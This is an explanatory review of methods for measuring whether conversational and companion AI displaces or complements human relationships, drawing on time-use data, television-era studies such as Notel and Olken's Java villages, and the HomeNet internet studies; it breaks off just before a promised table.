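# Measuring whether conversational AI displaces or complements human relationships

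## What displacement and complementarity mean, and how they would show

Conversational AI systems are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Some are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, which people use mostly for practical tasks and sometimes for company. Others, such as Character.AI, let users talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. The term "companion AI" covers any conversational system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked whether new media take up time that people would otherwise spend with one another. They asked this first about television, then about the internet and social media, and now about conversational AI.

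Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% of whom said they had an AI companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with a companion also had a friend. A count of friendships cannot show whether they see that friend less than they would without the companion.

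Displacement means that using a technology causes people to have less human contact than they would have had without it. Complementarity means that using it causes them to have more human contact, or better contact, than they would have had without it. If a person begins talking to a chatbot for 40 minutes a day, for example, the relevant comparison is with the contact that person would have had with friends and family over the same months without the chatbot. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, and most of the disagreement in this field is about what can substitute for it.

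### Contact, purposes, quality and loneliness

Starting to use a chatbot can change how much time a person spends with others, what they turn to each other for (such as advice, comfort and company), the quality of that contact, and how lonely the person feels. These four things need not change together.

A man who used to ring his brother for advice about the car may start asking ChatGPT instead, but still ring his brother just as often to talk about football. His minutes of contact stay the same even though the chatbot has replaced his brother for advice about the car. A woman who complains about her job to a chatbot may have shorter but more pleasant dinners with her husband, which is displacement in the time they spend together and complementarity in its quality. Loneliness is an even less direct measure. It is a feeling about whether one's relationships are good enough, and a comforting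 chatbot can reduce it even while the person sees fewer people.

Researchers often treat the loss of time with other people and its effect on well-being as a single claim. *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) describes social displacement as the proposition that social media time replaces face-to-face time, particularly with close friends and family, and so reduces well-being. But social media could replace face-to-face time without reducing well-being, so a study that measures only loneliness has not measured displacement.

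### The 24-hour budget and functional equivalence

Because the length of a day is fixed, forty minutes with a chatbot must either replace forty minutes of something else or overlap with it. In *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008) gave the name "hydraulic" theory to the pessimistic view that time online competes with time face to face.

Time spent with an AI has to come from some other activity, but not necessarily from time with other people. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day in 2025 on socialising and communicating as their main activity, and 2.6 hours watching television. The survey counts meals with family as eating, so the 35 minutes is well below total human contact. A new 40-minute daily AI habit could replace all of the average person's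 recorded socialising, or it could come entirely out of television and leave nearly two hours of viewing.

*What Are We Not Doing When We're Online* (Wallsten, 2013) used about 124,000 responses to the same survey, from 2003 to 2011, to estimate which activities online leisure had replaced. Each extra minute of online leisure was associated with 0.27 fewer minutes of work, 0.12 fewer of sleep and 0.29 fewer of all other leisure, about half of it television and video. Offline socialising accounted for 0.05 of a minute, or three seconds. These estimates suggest that a new activity can take small amounts of time from many others, but they are correlations, and people who spend more leisure time online may differ from others in ways unrelated to the internet.

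People can use chatbots on the bus or in front of the television, and the American survey records only one main activity at a time, so it would miss this overlapping use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways practical use might affect social life. Finishing a chore faster with a chatbot frees time, some of which may go to friends. But asking a chatbot a question may also replace a chat with the colleague or relative whom the user would have asked.

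Functional equivalence is the hypothesis that a new technology replaces the activities that served the same purpose, as the car replaced the horse. In *Where Does the Time Go?*, Hall, Johnson and Ross describe a similar idea, "functional similarity". They also describe a principle about "marginal fringe activities", which holds that new media tend to take a little time from several unstructured free-time activities, because people have less control over hours of work or school. Drawing on earlier television research, they add that whether displacement does good or harm depends on what it replaces, so losing an hour of tedium matters little.

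Under the functional equivalence hypothesis, a general-purpose assistant would first displace search engines, reference books and helpful colleagues. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, information-seeking 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The same hypothesis implies that companion AI would directly displace friends and partners, because they also provide company and comfort.

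The displacement hypothesis may not hold. *Assessing the displacement effects of the Internet* (Lee and Leung, 2006) contrasts a "more-less" prediction, in which time spent on a new medium reduces time spent on the old one, with a "more-more" prediction, in which a person with a strong need tries to meet it through every available source. For example, someone who badly wants to talk may talk to both a chatbot and friends.

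### A worked example

Ana is an invented office worker who has just moved to a new city. The table gives her average day, in minutes, in the month before she started using a chatbot and again six months later.

| Activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 480 | 475 | −5 |
| Work and commuting | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Housework, solitary meals, personal care | 210 | 205 | −5 |
| Television and video | 150 | 135 | −15 |
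| Other leisure alone | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Time with friends and family, including calls | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Chatbot | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Total | 1,440 | 1,440 | 0 |

The displacement ratio is a useful summary of such a table. It is the number of minutes of human contact lost for each extra minute of AI use that access to the AI causes. This working definition is not an established statistic, though Wallsten's 0.05 is closely related. Ana lost 10 minutes of contact and gained 40 minutes of chatbot use, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, or fifteen seconds of contact lost for each extra minute with the chatbot.

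That figure blames the chatbot for everything that happened to Ana in six months. She had just moved, and ties to friends in the old city may have been thinning out anyway. Suppose researchers find people who resembled Ana at the start, moved when she did and never took up a chatbot, and suppose that their contact fell from 70 minutes to 64. Then 64 is the best available guess at what Ana's contact would have been, and the calculation becomes:

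displacement ratio = (contact without access − contact with access) ÷ (AI use with access − AI use without access)

= (64 − 60) ÷ (40 − 0) = 0.10

More than half of the apparent effect has gone. If the comparison group had fallen to 57 minutes, the ratio would have been (57 − 60) ÷ 40, or about −0.08. A negative value means complementarity. In this case, Ana would have spent less time with people after she took up the chatbot, but more than she would have without it.

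Real comparisons need the same correction, because time with other people has been falling for decades, since well before social media. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put socialising at 41 minutes a day in 2015 and 35 in 2025. In the same survey, socialising among 15- to 24-year-olds fell from an hour to 35 minutes a day over 20 years (Pandey, 2026, *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*). Hall and Liu found that face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021 (University of Kansas, 2022, *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says*).

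The trend matters more in longer studies. Six minutes over ten years is about half a minute a year, which barely affects a six-month study but accounts for the whole apparent effect when comparing 2015 with 2025. Over short periods, events such as Ana's move are likely to be the bigger problem, especially if they also led people to the chatbot.

### Terms for reading the studies

Selection means that the people who choose a technology already differ from those who do not. Owners of running shoes are fitter than other people, but much of the difference was there before they bought the shoes. Lee and Leung's survey of 388 internet users in Hong Kong shows how much selection can mislead. Users who spent more minutes online also watched more television (a correlation of 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1). When Lee and Leung looked at shares of each person's total media time instead, the correlation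 was −0.47. They attribute the difference to people having different amounts of time for media, so that those with ten hours to fill do more of everything than those with five. The second figure also needs some caution, because a larger share for one medium leaves a smaller share for the others by arithmetic alone.

Reverse causation occurs when the supposed outcome drives the supposed cause. People who take painkillers have more headaches than people who do not, because headaches lead people to take painkillers. Similarly, loneliness may lead people to use chatbots.

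A panel study measures the same people two or more times, which lets researchers see whether chatbot use or contact with other people changed first. Researchers can still mistake the cause if another event, such as a move or a break-up, changes both between measurements.

A randomised experiment protects against this, on average, because chance decides who gets what. For example, an employer who wants to know whether gym passes improve health can hand them out by lottery and compare winners with losers. With AI, researchers can give a chatbot to randomly chosen people (an adoption experiment) or pay randomly chosen users to stop for a while (a deactivation experiment).

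Some people who win a gym pass in a lottery will never use it, and some who lose will buy their own. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone who won and everyone who lost, whether or not they went to the gym. Excluding the winners who never went would reintroduce selection bias, because those who go are probably more motivated. But the intention-to-treat effect shrinks when few people comply. The displacement ratio adjusts for this by dividing the contact lost by the AI use added. If the group with a chatbot averages 30 minutes of AI use and 62 of human contact, and the control group averages 10 and 64, the experiment has caused 20 extra minutes of AI use and 2 fewer minutes of contact, a ratio of 0.10. This calculation is valid only if the assignment affected contact only through AI use. That condition would not hold if, for instance, a study's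 daily surveys prompted one group to ring their friends more often.

A moderator is a trait or circumstance that changes the size or direction of an effect. For example, evening coffee keeps some people awake but not habitual drinkers, so habit moderates the effect of coffee on sleep. In research on chatbots, the usual possible moderators are prior loneliness, age and shyness.

Researchers often give effect sizes in standard deviations, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so an insole that adds 7 millimetres adds 0.1 of a standard deviation. On a loneliness scale, a fall of that size would leave the average person less lonely than about 54% of the original group, assuming the usual bell-shaped spread of scores. Standard deviations make different scales comparable, but an effect on socialising expressed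 this way cannot be used in a displacement ratio unless we know how many minutes one standard deviation is.

### Who gains: two rival predictions

An average ratio near zero could mean that chatbots don't affect anyone's social life, or that some people gain contact while others lose it. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, sets out two opposing predictions about who would gain from the early internet.

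The "rich get richer" hypothesis is that sociable people with plenty of support benefit most from a new social tool, since they already have the skills and the network to use it well. The "social compensation" hypothesis is that introverted or poorly supported people benefit most, since the tool gives them connections and help that they lack locally. It also implies that people with good relationships may lose out if they swap strong ties for weaker ones. Kiesler and colleagues compare this to the finding that cancer patients with supportive spouses can do worse after joining a peer support group. Their data from the late 1990s mostly favoured "rich get richer".

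Both predictions apply to chatbots, but only partly. A sociable person might use an assistant to plan a party and then hold it. A shy person might use one to rehearse a difficult conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interaction. But social compensation on the early internet worked largely through meeting people, so researchers could expect loneliness to fall as contact rose. An isolated person who talks to a chatbot may feel less lonely and still meet nobody, and a researcher could count that result as compensation or as failure, depending on whether the study measured loneliness or contact.

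The displacement ratio can also mislead for isolated users. Someone who sees others for five minutes a day can lose at most five minutes, so their ratio will be small even if chatbot use replaces all of that contact. For these users, the share of contact lost is more informative.

### A reply with no person behind it

Television gave viewers a kind of company, but nobody on the screen answered them. With email, another person wrote back. Kiesler and colleagues worried that online talk would crowd out better conversation face to face or by telephone. But even if an hour of writing to a sister replaced an hour on the telephone with her, the two sisters were still in touch. Researchers who studied email had to decide whether to count it as human contact. A chatbot replies at once and at any hour, but time alone with one is never human contact because no other person is there.

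Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, point out that when users turn their attention from relatives, partners or friends to an AI companion, those people also lose interaction and support, even if they have never used one. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. His loss, measured in minutes of company, need not equal hers. If a user misses a dinner for four, the other three still have one another, but if she cancels an evening with someone who lives alone, that person may have no company. To measure these losses, researchers would have to question partners and friends as well as users.

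## Television: what people gave up to watch it

Researchers have studied how new entertainments cut into other leisure activities since at least 1909. According to McDonald and Dimmick, most of that work suggests that a new medium takes time mainly from older media, as functional equivalence predicts. The first television researchers expected the same, which influenced what they measured. Bogart (1956), in *The Age of Television*, for example, compared radio listening, book reading and magazine reading in homes with and without a television.

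### Counting the rival media

Thomas Coffin's study of Fort Wayne, Indiana, one of the more careful early efforts, recorded the media habits of 2,500 people over six months in which the city got its first television station. John Robinson summarised the results in a chapter of Rubinstein, Comstock and Murray's *Television in Day-to-Day Life*. People who bought a set went from 12 minutes of television a day to 173. They cut radio from 122 minutes to 52, newspapers from 39 to 32 and magazines from 17 to 10. People who did not buy a set kept their old habits, so a general decline in radio does not explain the drop in listening among buyers.

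The Fort Wayne buyers had given up 84 minutes of other media and gained 161 minutes of television. The remaining 77 minutes, almost half of the television time, must have come from activities that Coffin had not asked about. These included films and books, but Robinson thought they could explain only a small part of the gap. A survey can detect displacement only among the activities it asks about.

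The Videotown study, which ran from 1948 to 1958 in New Brunswick, New Jersey, included questions about social life. In 1951, television ownership in the town jumped from 20% to 50%, and visiting and entertaining on a typical day fell from 25% to 13%. They stayed low for five years and then began to recover, even though set owners were not watching any less. A study that ended in 1953 would have reported a large loss of social contact with no sign that it might be temporary.

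Cinema attendance in Videotown also fell sharply in the year television ownership rose rapidly, both among owners and among people without a set. A new medium can change life for people who do not use it, for instance if their friends stop going out. A comparison of users with non-users will miss any loss that both groups share.

In Britain, William Belson studied nine other leisure activities in the early 1950s. People who acquired a set went less often to the theatre, the ballet and historic places, but more often to art galleries and horse racing, both of which television covered heavily. Robinson reports that in a later study, Belson found that families with a set entertained considerably more at home but took far less part in social activities elsewhere. Television's apparent effect on social life would therefore have depended on whether a survey measured visitors, outings or both.

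Other researchers studied children. Himmelweit (1958), in *Television and the Child*, drew on eleven studies to look for general principles about which leisure activities television displaces. Schramm (1961), in *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, could not find a suitable American town without television, so he compared two Canadian communities, one of which did not have it yet. American children with television went to bed 13 minutes later than those without. But as Robinson pointed out, this does not prove that they slept less, because they might also have got up later. Researchers needed a record of the whole day to find out.

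### The whole day in 1965

A time diary provides that record without the researcher having to guess which activities to ask about. In 1965 and 1966, survey teams in twelve countries collected diaries for a project directed by the Hungarian sociologist Alexander Szalai. The project was about industrialisation, but the teams used the same methods everywhere and noted who had a television set, so Robinson could compare the days of owners and non-owners.

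Across the twelve countries, people with a television watched it for nearly 90 minutes a day. Compared with people without one, they spent about 60% less time listening to the radio, 53% less at the cinema and 30% less reading books and magazines. These reductions freed only about 2.5 hours a week. Another 2.5 hours came from social activities outside the home and the travel they involved, partly offset by more socialising at home. Close to 4 hours came from activities that don't count as free time, mainly sleep, grooming, gardening and laundry.

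These losses add up to about 9 hours a week, but 90 minutes of viewing a day comes to more than 10, mostly because people without a set also watched about 11 minutes a day. Some of them watched in other people's homes. About 6% of non-owners reported watching at home, although they had said they had no set. Robinson suspected that these reports were coding errors or came from people who had not paid their licence fee.

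The table below regroups Robinson's figures for 14 survey sites in 11 of the countries, covering nearly 25,000 people. It shows average minutes per day, and some figures are off by a minute because of rounding.

| Activity | Without a set | With a set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 11 | 88 | +76 |
| Radio, cinema and reading | 55 | 36 | −19 |
| Visiting, entertaining and conversation | 65 | 52 | −14 |
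| Other free time, study, organisations, non-work travel | 139 | 123 | −16 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care | 636 | 619 | −17 |
| Housework, gardening and shopping | 211 | 197 | −13 |
| Paid work and childcare | 323 | 326 | +3 |
| Total | 1,440 | 1,440 | 0 |

Only a quarter of the extra viewing time came from other media. Television owners slept about 13 minutes less and listened to 8 minutes less radio, which cut their sleep by less than 3% but their radio listening by 61%. Someone who had given up the radio would probably notice, but might well not notice sleeping 13 minutes less. People asked directly what television had replaced could therefore fail to mention the larger loss.

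If the differences were entirely due to television, the displacement ratio would be 14 ÷ 76, or about 0.18, which is eleven fewer seconds of socialising for each extra minute of viewing. That is more than three times Wallsten's estimate for online leisure. But this ratio counts an evening of watching television with family as viewing and not as contact. The diaries also recorded who was present, and they show that owners spent 36 fewer minutes a day alone than non-owners. Owners spent 30 more minutes with their spouse and children together, 14 fewer with friends and relatives, and 9 fewer with neighbours.

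Television probably seemed to bring families together at the expense of everyone else in large part because people with families were more likely to buy a set. When Robinson looked only at employed married men with children, most of the difference between owners and non-owners disappeared. Owners in this group spent 7 fewer minutes alone, 4 more with their spouse and children together, 3 fewer with friends and relatives, and 5 fewer with neighbours.

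The study's main weakness is that the survey teams questioned each person only once, so nobody knows how owners spent their days before they bought a set. Among employed men, 75% of those in white-collar households owned a set, against 58% in blue-collar households. Owners also spent less time on jobs such as tending the heating and fetching water, but Robinson suspected this was because they were more likely to have central heating and running water.

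Television owners slept at least six minutes less in 12 of the 14 sites, and spent less time on social visits away from home in 12, but the difference in gardening came largely from two towns, one in Yugoslavia and one in Hungary. The overall pattern remained after statistical adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Agreement between countries does not rule out selection, because better-off families may have bought sets first in all of them. But selection does not always produce differences this large, since Robinson found hardly any when he later compared internet users with non-users.

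### Putnam's missing joiners

The same problem arises, on a larger scale, in the best-known argument against television. In *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, Putnam (1995) blamed television for much of the decline in Americans' participation in groups and community life, which he described as a loss of "social capital", the networks, norms and trust that help people act together. He set out an important clue both there and in Prospect's *Who killed civic America?* (1996). Americans who grew up before television and came of age during the Depression and the Second World War were far more involved in their communities than the later generations who grew up with it.

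Within one country, a person's year of birth largely determines whether they grew up with television, so it is hard to separate television's effect from other differences between generations. Suppose Americans born in 1925 belong to three groups on average, and those born in 1955 belong to two. Almost everyone in the younger generation had a television at home as a child and almost nobody in the older one did, so the figures would look the same whether television explained all of the difference or none of it. The older generation also lived through the Depression and the Second World War, either of which might have made them keener to join groups.

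Comparing heavy and light viewers born in the same year would remove the difference between generations, but it would bring back selection and reverse causation. People who belong to no clubs, for example, have more free evenings to watch television. Researchers need to compare people of the same age whose access to television differs for reasons unrelated to how sociable they are. They can find such people in places that television reached late.

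### A town before and after television

In 1973 the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams heard about a Canadian town that had no television reception but was due to get it within a year. Her team gave the town the pseudonym Notel and compared it with two similar towns, which they called Unitel and Multitel. Unitel received only the public broadcaster CBC, while Multitel received CBC and the three large American networks. The researchers studied all three towns before television came to Notel and again two years later.

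Median weekly viewing in 1973 was zero hours in Notel, 21 in Unitel and 23 in Multitel, according to Williams's account of the study in Steinbring and Granzberg's *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective* (1980). Two years later it was 25 hours in all three, and about 90% of people in Notel had a television.

Notel's residents had not chosen to go without television, so the comparison between towns does not depend on who wanted it. The researchers compared whole towns, including residents who never bought a set, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. The changes in the comparison towns show how much Notel would probably have changed even if television had not arrived.

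One of the clearest results came from a test that asked children to name as many uses as they could for a common object, such as a newspaper. Before television arrived, children in Notel did better than those in the other towns. Two years later their scores had dropped and the towns no longer differed. The researcher who gave the tests had the impression that many of the children's answers came from things they had tried in play, and that the Notel children had tried more things. If so, television lowered the scores by displacing play.

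Television's effect on reading can depend on whether children have already learned to read when it arrives. Two years after Notel got television, its third-graders, who had been just learning to read in first grade when it came, read less well than third-graders in the other towns. Children who could already read well by then showed no sign of losing the skill.

To study social life, Williams and Gordon Handford avoided a short list of rival activities. For each town they drew up a list of the public places and events of the past year, down to particular funerals and sports days. They then asked residents which ones they had taken part in and what they had done there. When Putnam needed evidence that television causes people to withdraw from community life, this was the only study he relied on, according to Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*

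Hundreds of children took the tests, but television arrived in only one town, so anything else that happened in Notel in those two years, such as the departure of a good teacher, could look like an effect of television. Williams checked for such changes and found few, although the road between Notel and Unitel improved at about the same time. Two years is also short, given that visiting in Videotown stayed low for five years before it began to recover.

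### Mountains in Java

Olken's own study repeated the comparison across 606 villages in East and Central Java, using surveys from 2003 and 2004. Television signals travel best in a straight line, so a mountain can block a station that people in a nearby village receive clearly. Olken compared villages within the same district. Households could receive about five of the nine stations in the survey on average, but the number varied with the terrain.

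The design works only if villages behind mountains do not differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect social life. Olken tested this with 24 characteristics, including the number of mosques and the presence of sports or youth groups in 1990, before private television arrived. Three were related to reception, but none were after Olken dropped the two most extreme of the 155 subdistricts.

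Each extra channel a village could receive added about 14 minutes a day of media use, 7 of television and 7 of radio. Places with good television reception also tend to have good radio reception, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. With each extra channel, a village had about 7% fewer social groups, and the average adult took part in about 4% fewer types of group over three months. The losses were largest among neighbourhood associations, school committees and groups that did voluntary work for the village. Groups in which members pooled their savings fell by about 14%. Religious groups showed no clear decline.

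A rough calculation suggests that the loss of time was modest. Fourteen minutes a day comes to about 21 hours over three months. In the same period, villagers with one more channel reported about one fewer group meeting, out of an average of 23. If a meeting lasts two hours, which the survey did not measure, the displacement ratio for meetings is about 2 ÷ 21, or 0.09. This ratio is uncertain because the estimate for meetings was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Still, a small loss of time may end a group that needs a minimum number of people to turn up.

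Olken found no sign that villagers had swapped formal meetings for evenings at a friend's house, perhaps to watch television there. Visits between friends and neighbours also seemed to fall, although not every analysis showed this clearly. The decline was strongest for visits to and from households without a television. Olken suggests that owners with more channels to choose from may have preferred to stay at home instead of visiting neighbours who had no set. If so, some of the people who lost company had not taken up television themselves.

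The share of villagers who said that people in general can be trusted also dropped by about 4 percentage points with each extra channel, from an average of 25%. Olken takes this as a sign that television and radio did more than use up time. The programmes may have changed people's attitudes, in which case dividing lost contact by minutes of viewing would attribute to viewing time an effect of the content. Bühler, who also used the staggered arrival of television, found that television reduced voter turnout only in districts that got public television. Districts with private television had the same technology but different programmes.

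Putnam and others also argued that losing social capital makes government worse. All the villages in Olken's survey were building roads with public money, and engineers estimated how much of the spending was missing. Attendance at meetings about the roads fell by about 3% with each extra channel. But the number of people who spoke did not fall, and no more money went missing than in villages with fewer channels.

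As a further check, Olken looked at rural Indonesia as a whole before and after private television spread from 1993. Until then, most of the country had a single government channel. By the mid-2000s, as many as eleven stations were broadcasting, but some areas could receive far more of them than others. Each additional channel reduced the share of people who had taken part in any social organisation in the past three months, which averaged 54%, by 2.4 percentage points. When Olken used only the differences in reception caused by mountains, the estimated reduction rose to 8 points. The number of types of organisation in a village also fell slightly, but in the mountain-based estimate the fall was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

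### What to carry over to chatbots

Coffin missed almost half of what television replaced because he asked only about activities that obviously competed with it. A study of chatbots that did the same could overlook lost sleep or skipped housework. It could also find a small drop in social contact without showing where the rest of the time came from. Measuring how people spend the whole day avoids both problems.

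Natural experiments like the one Java's mountains created are harder to find for chatbots, because anyone with an internet connection can usually reach one. Researchers might instead use a launch that comes months later in one country than in its neighbour, or a language that a chatbot handles badly. They would have to check, as Olken did, that the places with and without good access were alike beforehand. They would also need to follow them for longer than the two years of the Notel study, since social habits can recover after the novelty wears off.

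## The HomeNet studies: early harm from the internet that later faded

In 1995 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began giving Pittsburgh families computers and internet access to study how they used them. The project, called HomeNet, produced the most influential early evidence that the internet harms people's social lives. A few years later the same team went back to the families and found that most of the harm had faded.

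### Pittsburgh families go online

*HomeNet* (Kraut, Scherlis and colleagues, 1996) describes the study's first 48 families, recruited through high-school newspapers in four neighbourhoods. The researchers lent each family a computer or sold it one at half price, and provided a modem, a second telephone line, about three hours of training and an internet account for everyone over eight who wanted one. More families, some recruited through community organisations, brought the total to 93. A server recorded each person's hours online, emails and website visits, so nobody had to estimate their own use.

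People's use varied widely. In the first 22 weeks, 31 of the 157 people with accounts never logged in. Of those who logged in, about 12% sent no email, while one person sent more than 2,500. In 41 of the 48 families, the heaviest user was a child. Participants had expected computers to be useful for schoolwork and household chores, but chatting soon became the main use, especially among teenagers.

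Kraut, Patterson and colleagues' *Internet paradox* (1998) reported the main results, from 169 people in 73 households who were surveyed just before going online and again 12 to 18 months later. The more people used the internet between the surveys, the more their communication with family members at home declined, the more their social circles shrank, and the more their loneliness and depressive symptoms increased. The team called this a paradox because people used the internet mainly to communicate, which is usually good for them.

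Kiesler and colleagues later described the effects as "small but reliable". They also listed a rise in stress and declines in people's local social circles and their circles of more distant friends and relatives. The family communication result is the closest to displacement, since the surveys asked how much time people spent talking with other family members. A smaller social circle could mean less contact, or the same amount of contact with fewer people.

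### How a lagged regression works

The researchers did not simply compare heavy users with light users, because lonely people might have gone online more in the first place. They used a lagged regression, which predicts a person's score at one survey from their score at the previous survey and their internet use in between:

later loneliness = constant + a × earlier loneliness + b × internet use + other characteristics

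Suppose two people both score 2.0 on a four-point loneliness scale before they go online. One then spends an hour a week on the internet and the other spends five. At the second survey, the light user still scores 2.0 and the heavy user scores 2.2. Because they started with the same score, the regression attributes the 0.2 difference to the four extra hours, which makes *b* 0.05 per weekly hour. The real analysis estimates *b* from everyone's data at once, including people who started at different levels.

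This method deals with the simplest kind of reverse causation. In a later review, *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, Kraut and Burke add that the team also looked for reverse causation directly and found no sign that people who began the study lonely, depressed, stressed or poorly supported went on to use the internet more.

As in any panel study, the cause could have been something else that changed between the two surveys. Kraut and Burke acknowledge, for example, that growing dissatisfaction with relationships could have increased both internet use and depression in the HomeNet families.

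The press was less cautious. The New York Times (1998), in *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace*, reported that people who spent even a few hours a week online were lonelier and more depressed than they would have been if they had used the internet less. The study was not well designed to show how the same people would have felt with less use.

### No control group and an unusually sociable sample

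HomeNet began with a control group, but the researchers dropped it early because its members were bored and unwilling to continue, according to Zinberg's *Bad News From Cyberspace?* (1998). Everyone left in the study had internet access and chose how much to use it. The team randomised nothing, so selection could still affect the results.

A control group would also have shown how much social contact fell for other reasons. For example, 42% of the first participants were under 18, and some of them probably left school during the study, which can shrink a social circle. Because teenagers were also the heaviest internet users, the resulting drop in contact could look like an effect of being online.

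According to Zinberg, 256 people received computers and accounts, so about a third of them are missing from the 1998 results. If people who were happy online were less likely to fill in the second survey, for instance, the internet would look more harmful than it was.

The families were also more sociable than the general population when they joined. They had more contact to lose, so the internet may have harmed them without harming people who had fewer friends. Their high starting scores may also have fallen through regression to the mean. Unusually high or low scores are partly due to chance, so they tend to be closer to average the next time. J-PAL's *Regression to the mean* describes a programme meant to keep patients from returning to hospital. Its patients made fewer hospital visits over the next six months, but so did the comparison group.

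Regression to the mean could make the whole HomeNet sample seem to become less sociable. It would explain why heavy users declined more than light users only if the heavy users' first scores were more misleading. Suppose a teenager who usually scores 2.4 for loneliness answers the first survey in a good week and scores 2.0. Her father also scores 2.0, which is normal for him, so the regression analysis treats them as equally lonely at the start. By the second survey she is back at 2.4. If she has also used the internet more than her father, the analysis will attribute her higher score to the internet.

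The lack of a control group can also make the internet look beneficial. *In Defense of the Internet* (Shaw and Gant, 2002) describes a study in which 40 psychology students chatted online five times with an anonymous fellow student over about four to eight weeks. The students became less lonely and less depressed, but they might have felt better anyway, for example because they had made friends on their course.

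### The follow-up of 208 people

In February 1998 the HomeNet team surveyed the families for a third time. By then, about half the participants had been online for nearly three years and the other half for about two. Kiesler and colleagues included the 208 people who completed at least two of the three surveys, which is why their sample is larger than the original study's. The table shows how each outcome changed among people who used the internet more.

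| Outcome | Original study, first 12–18 months (169 people) | Follow-up, two to three years (208 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Family communication | Fell | No overall effect |
| Local social circle | Fell | No overall effect |
| Distant social circle | Fell | No overall effect |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose in the first 12–18 months, no effect afterwards |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose in the first 12–18 months, fell afterwards |

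The evidence of change over time is strongest for loneliness and depressive symptoms, because the effect of internet use on each differed clearly between the two periods. Kiesler and colleagues reported no such difference for family communication or social circles. The early losses of contact may have stopped or continued at a level too small to detect.

The second-period regression for loneliness started from people's scores in May 1997, when heavy users had already become lonelier. Finding no effect means that heavy users did not become even lonelier compared with light users, but it does not mean that they recovered from the earlier rise.

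Depressive symptoms fell with internet use in the second period, but chance could have produced both this fall and the earlier rise. Suppose the internet had no effect on depression, but heavy users happened to feel low when they answered the second survey. Symptoms would appear to rise with internet use between the first and second surveys, and fall with it between the second and third. More surveys would have made it easier to distinguish a temporary low mood from a lasting change.

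### People who bought computers and televisions

The team also recruited a new sample through newspaper advertisements, made up of people in the Pittsburgh area who had bought a computer or a television in the previous six months. The team surveyed participants in February 1998, six months later and again after a year. This time they relied on participants' own reports of their internet use, which agreed only moderately with server records.

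The two published accounts of this study give different sample sizes. Kiesler and colleagues refer to 446 people in 216 households, while the abstract of the journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, gives 406 people. Completion rates do not explain the difference, since about 96% of the 446 (roughly 428 people) answered the first survey and about 83% (roughly 370) answered each of the later ones. The 406 may be those who answered enough surveys for the analysis. Sampling error would be only about 5% larger with 406 people than with 446.

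In this sample, people who used the internet more had larger increases in face-to-face contact with friends and family (β = .09). β is a standardised effect, so someone whose internet use was one standard deviation higher had 0.09 of a standard deviation more contact than the regression would otherwise predict. If the standard deviation of daily contact were 60 minutes, that would be a little over five minutes a day. The published figures do not include the standard deviation in minutes, so they cannot be used to calculate a displacement ratio.

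Local and distant social circles also grew with internet use (β = .12 and .15), and telephone contact did not change. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people went online over the year, almost entirely among adults. This fits functional equivalence if adults were using the internet for entertainment, and there is little sign that time online replaced time with other people.

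Still, β = .09 is weak evidence of complementarity. The researchers tested more than 20 outcomes, so at the usual 5% threshold they could expect about one to appear significant by chance. The result also conflicts with another study that Kraut and Burke describe. In that study, people who communicated more with someone online at a given time also saw and telephoned that person more, but when the same people were followed over time, greater internet use went with a decline in visits.

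Introverts fared worse than extraverts in several ways. The effect of internet use on loneliness changed by −0.08 for each standard deviation of extraversion. If use had no effect on someone of average extraversion, an extra standard deviation of use would lower loneliness by 0.08 standard deviations for someone one standard deviation more extraverted, and raise it by the same amount for someone one standard deviation more introverted. Self-esteem, time pressure and negative feelings followed the same pattern, and extraverts gained more in community involvement.

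Kraut told a reporter that using the internet seemed to hurt introverts' "social connectedness" (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001). But Kiesler and colleagues did not report that introverts lost face-to-face contact, so the evidence of harm to introverts is mostly about how they felt.

### Why the harm might have faded

The harm may have faded because the HomeNet families learned to use the internet better, though the findings on stress count against this explanation. Getting online in 1995 was hard, and participants asked the project staff for help 122 times in the first six weeks. Shaw and Gant describe a study by LaRose and colleagues, who argued that depression linked to internet use probably came from the stress of problems such as failing to connect. Practice should have reduced that stress, yet stress was the one outcome that still got worse with use in the follow-up. It also rose slightly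 with use among the computer and television buyers.

The harm may also have faded because the families' friends and relatives came online. Kraut and Burke point out that most participants' close friends and relatives were not online during the first study, so even sociable uses of the internet could take time away from them. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. Online services also changed over those years. For example, instant messaging made it easier to talk to people one already knew, and more local information went online.

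These explanations are hard to separate because the HomeNet families gained two or three years of experience between 1995 and 1998, while the internet was also changing. By following a single group, researchers cannot distinguish an effect of experience, which depends on how long someone has been online, from an effect of period, which depends on the calendar year.

A better design would recruit a new group of beginners every two years and follow each group. The table shows how long each group would have been online at each survey.

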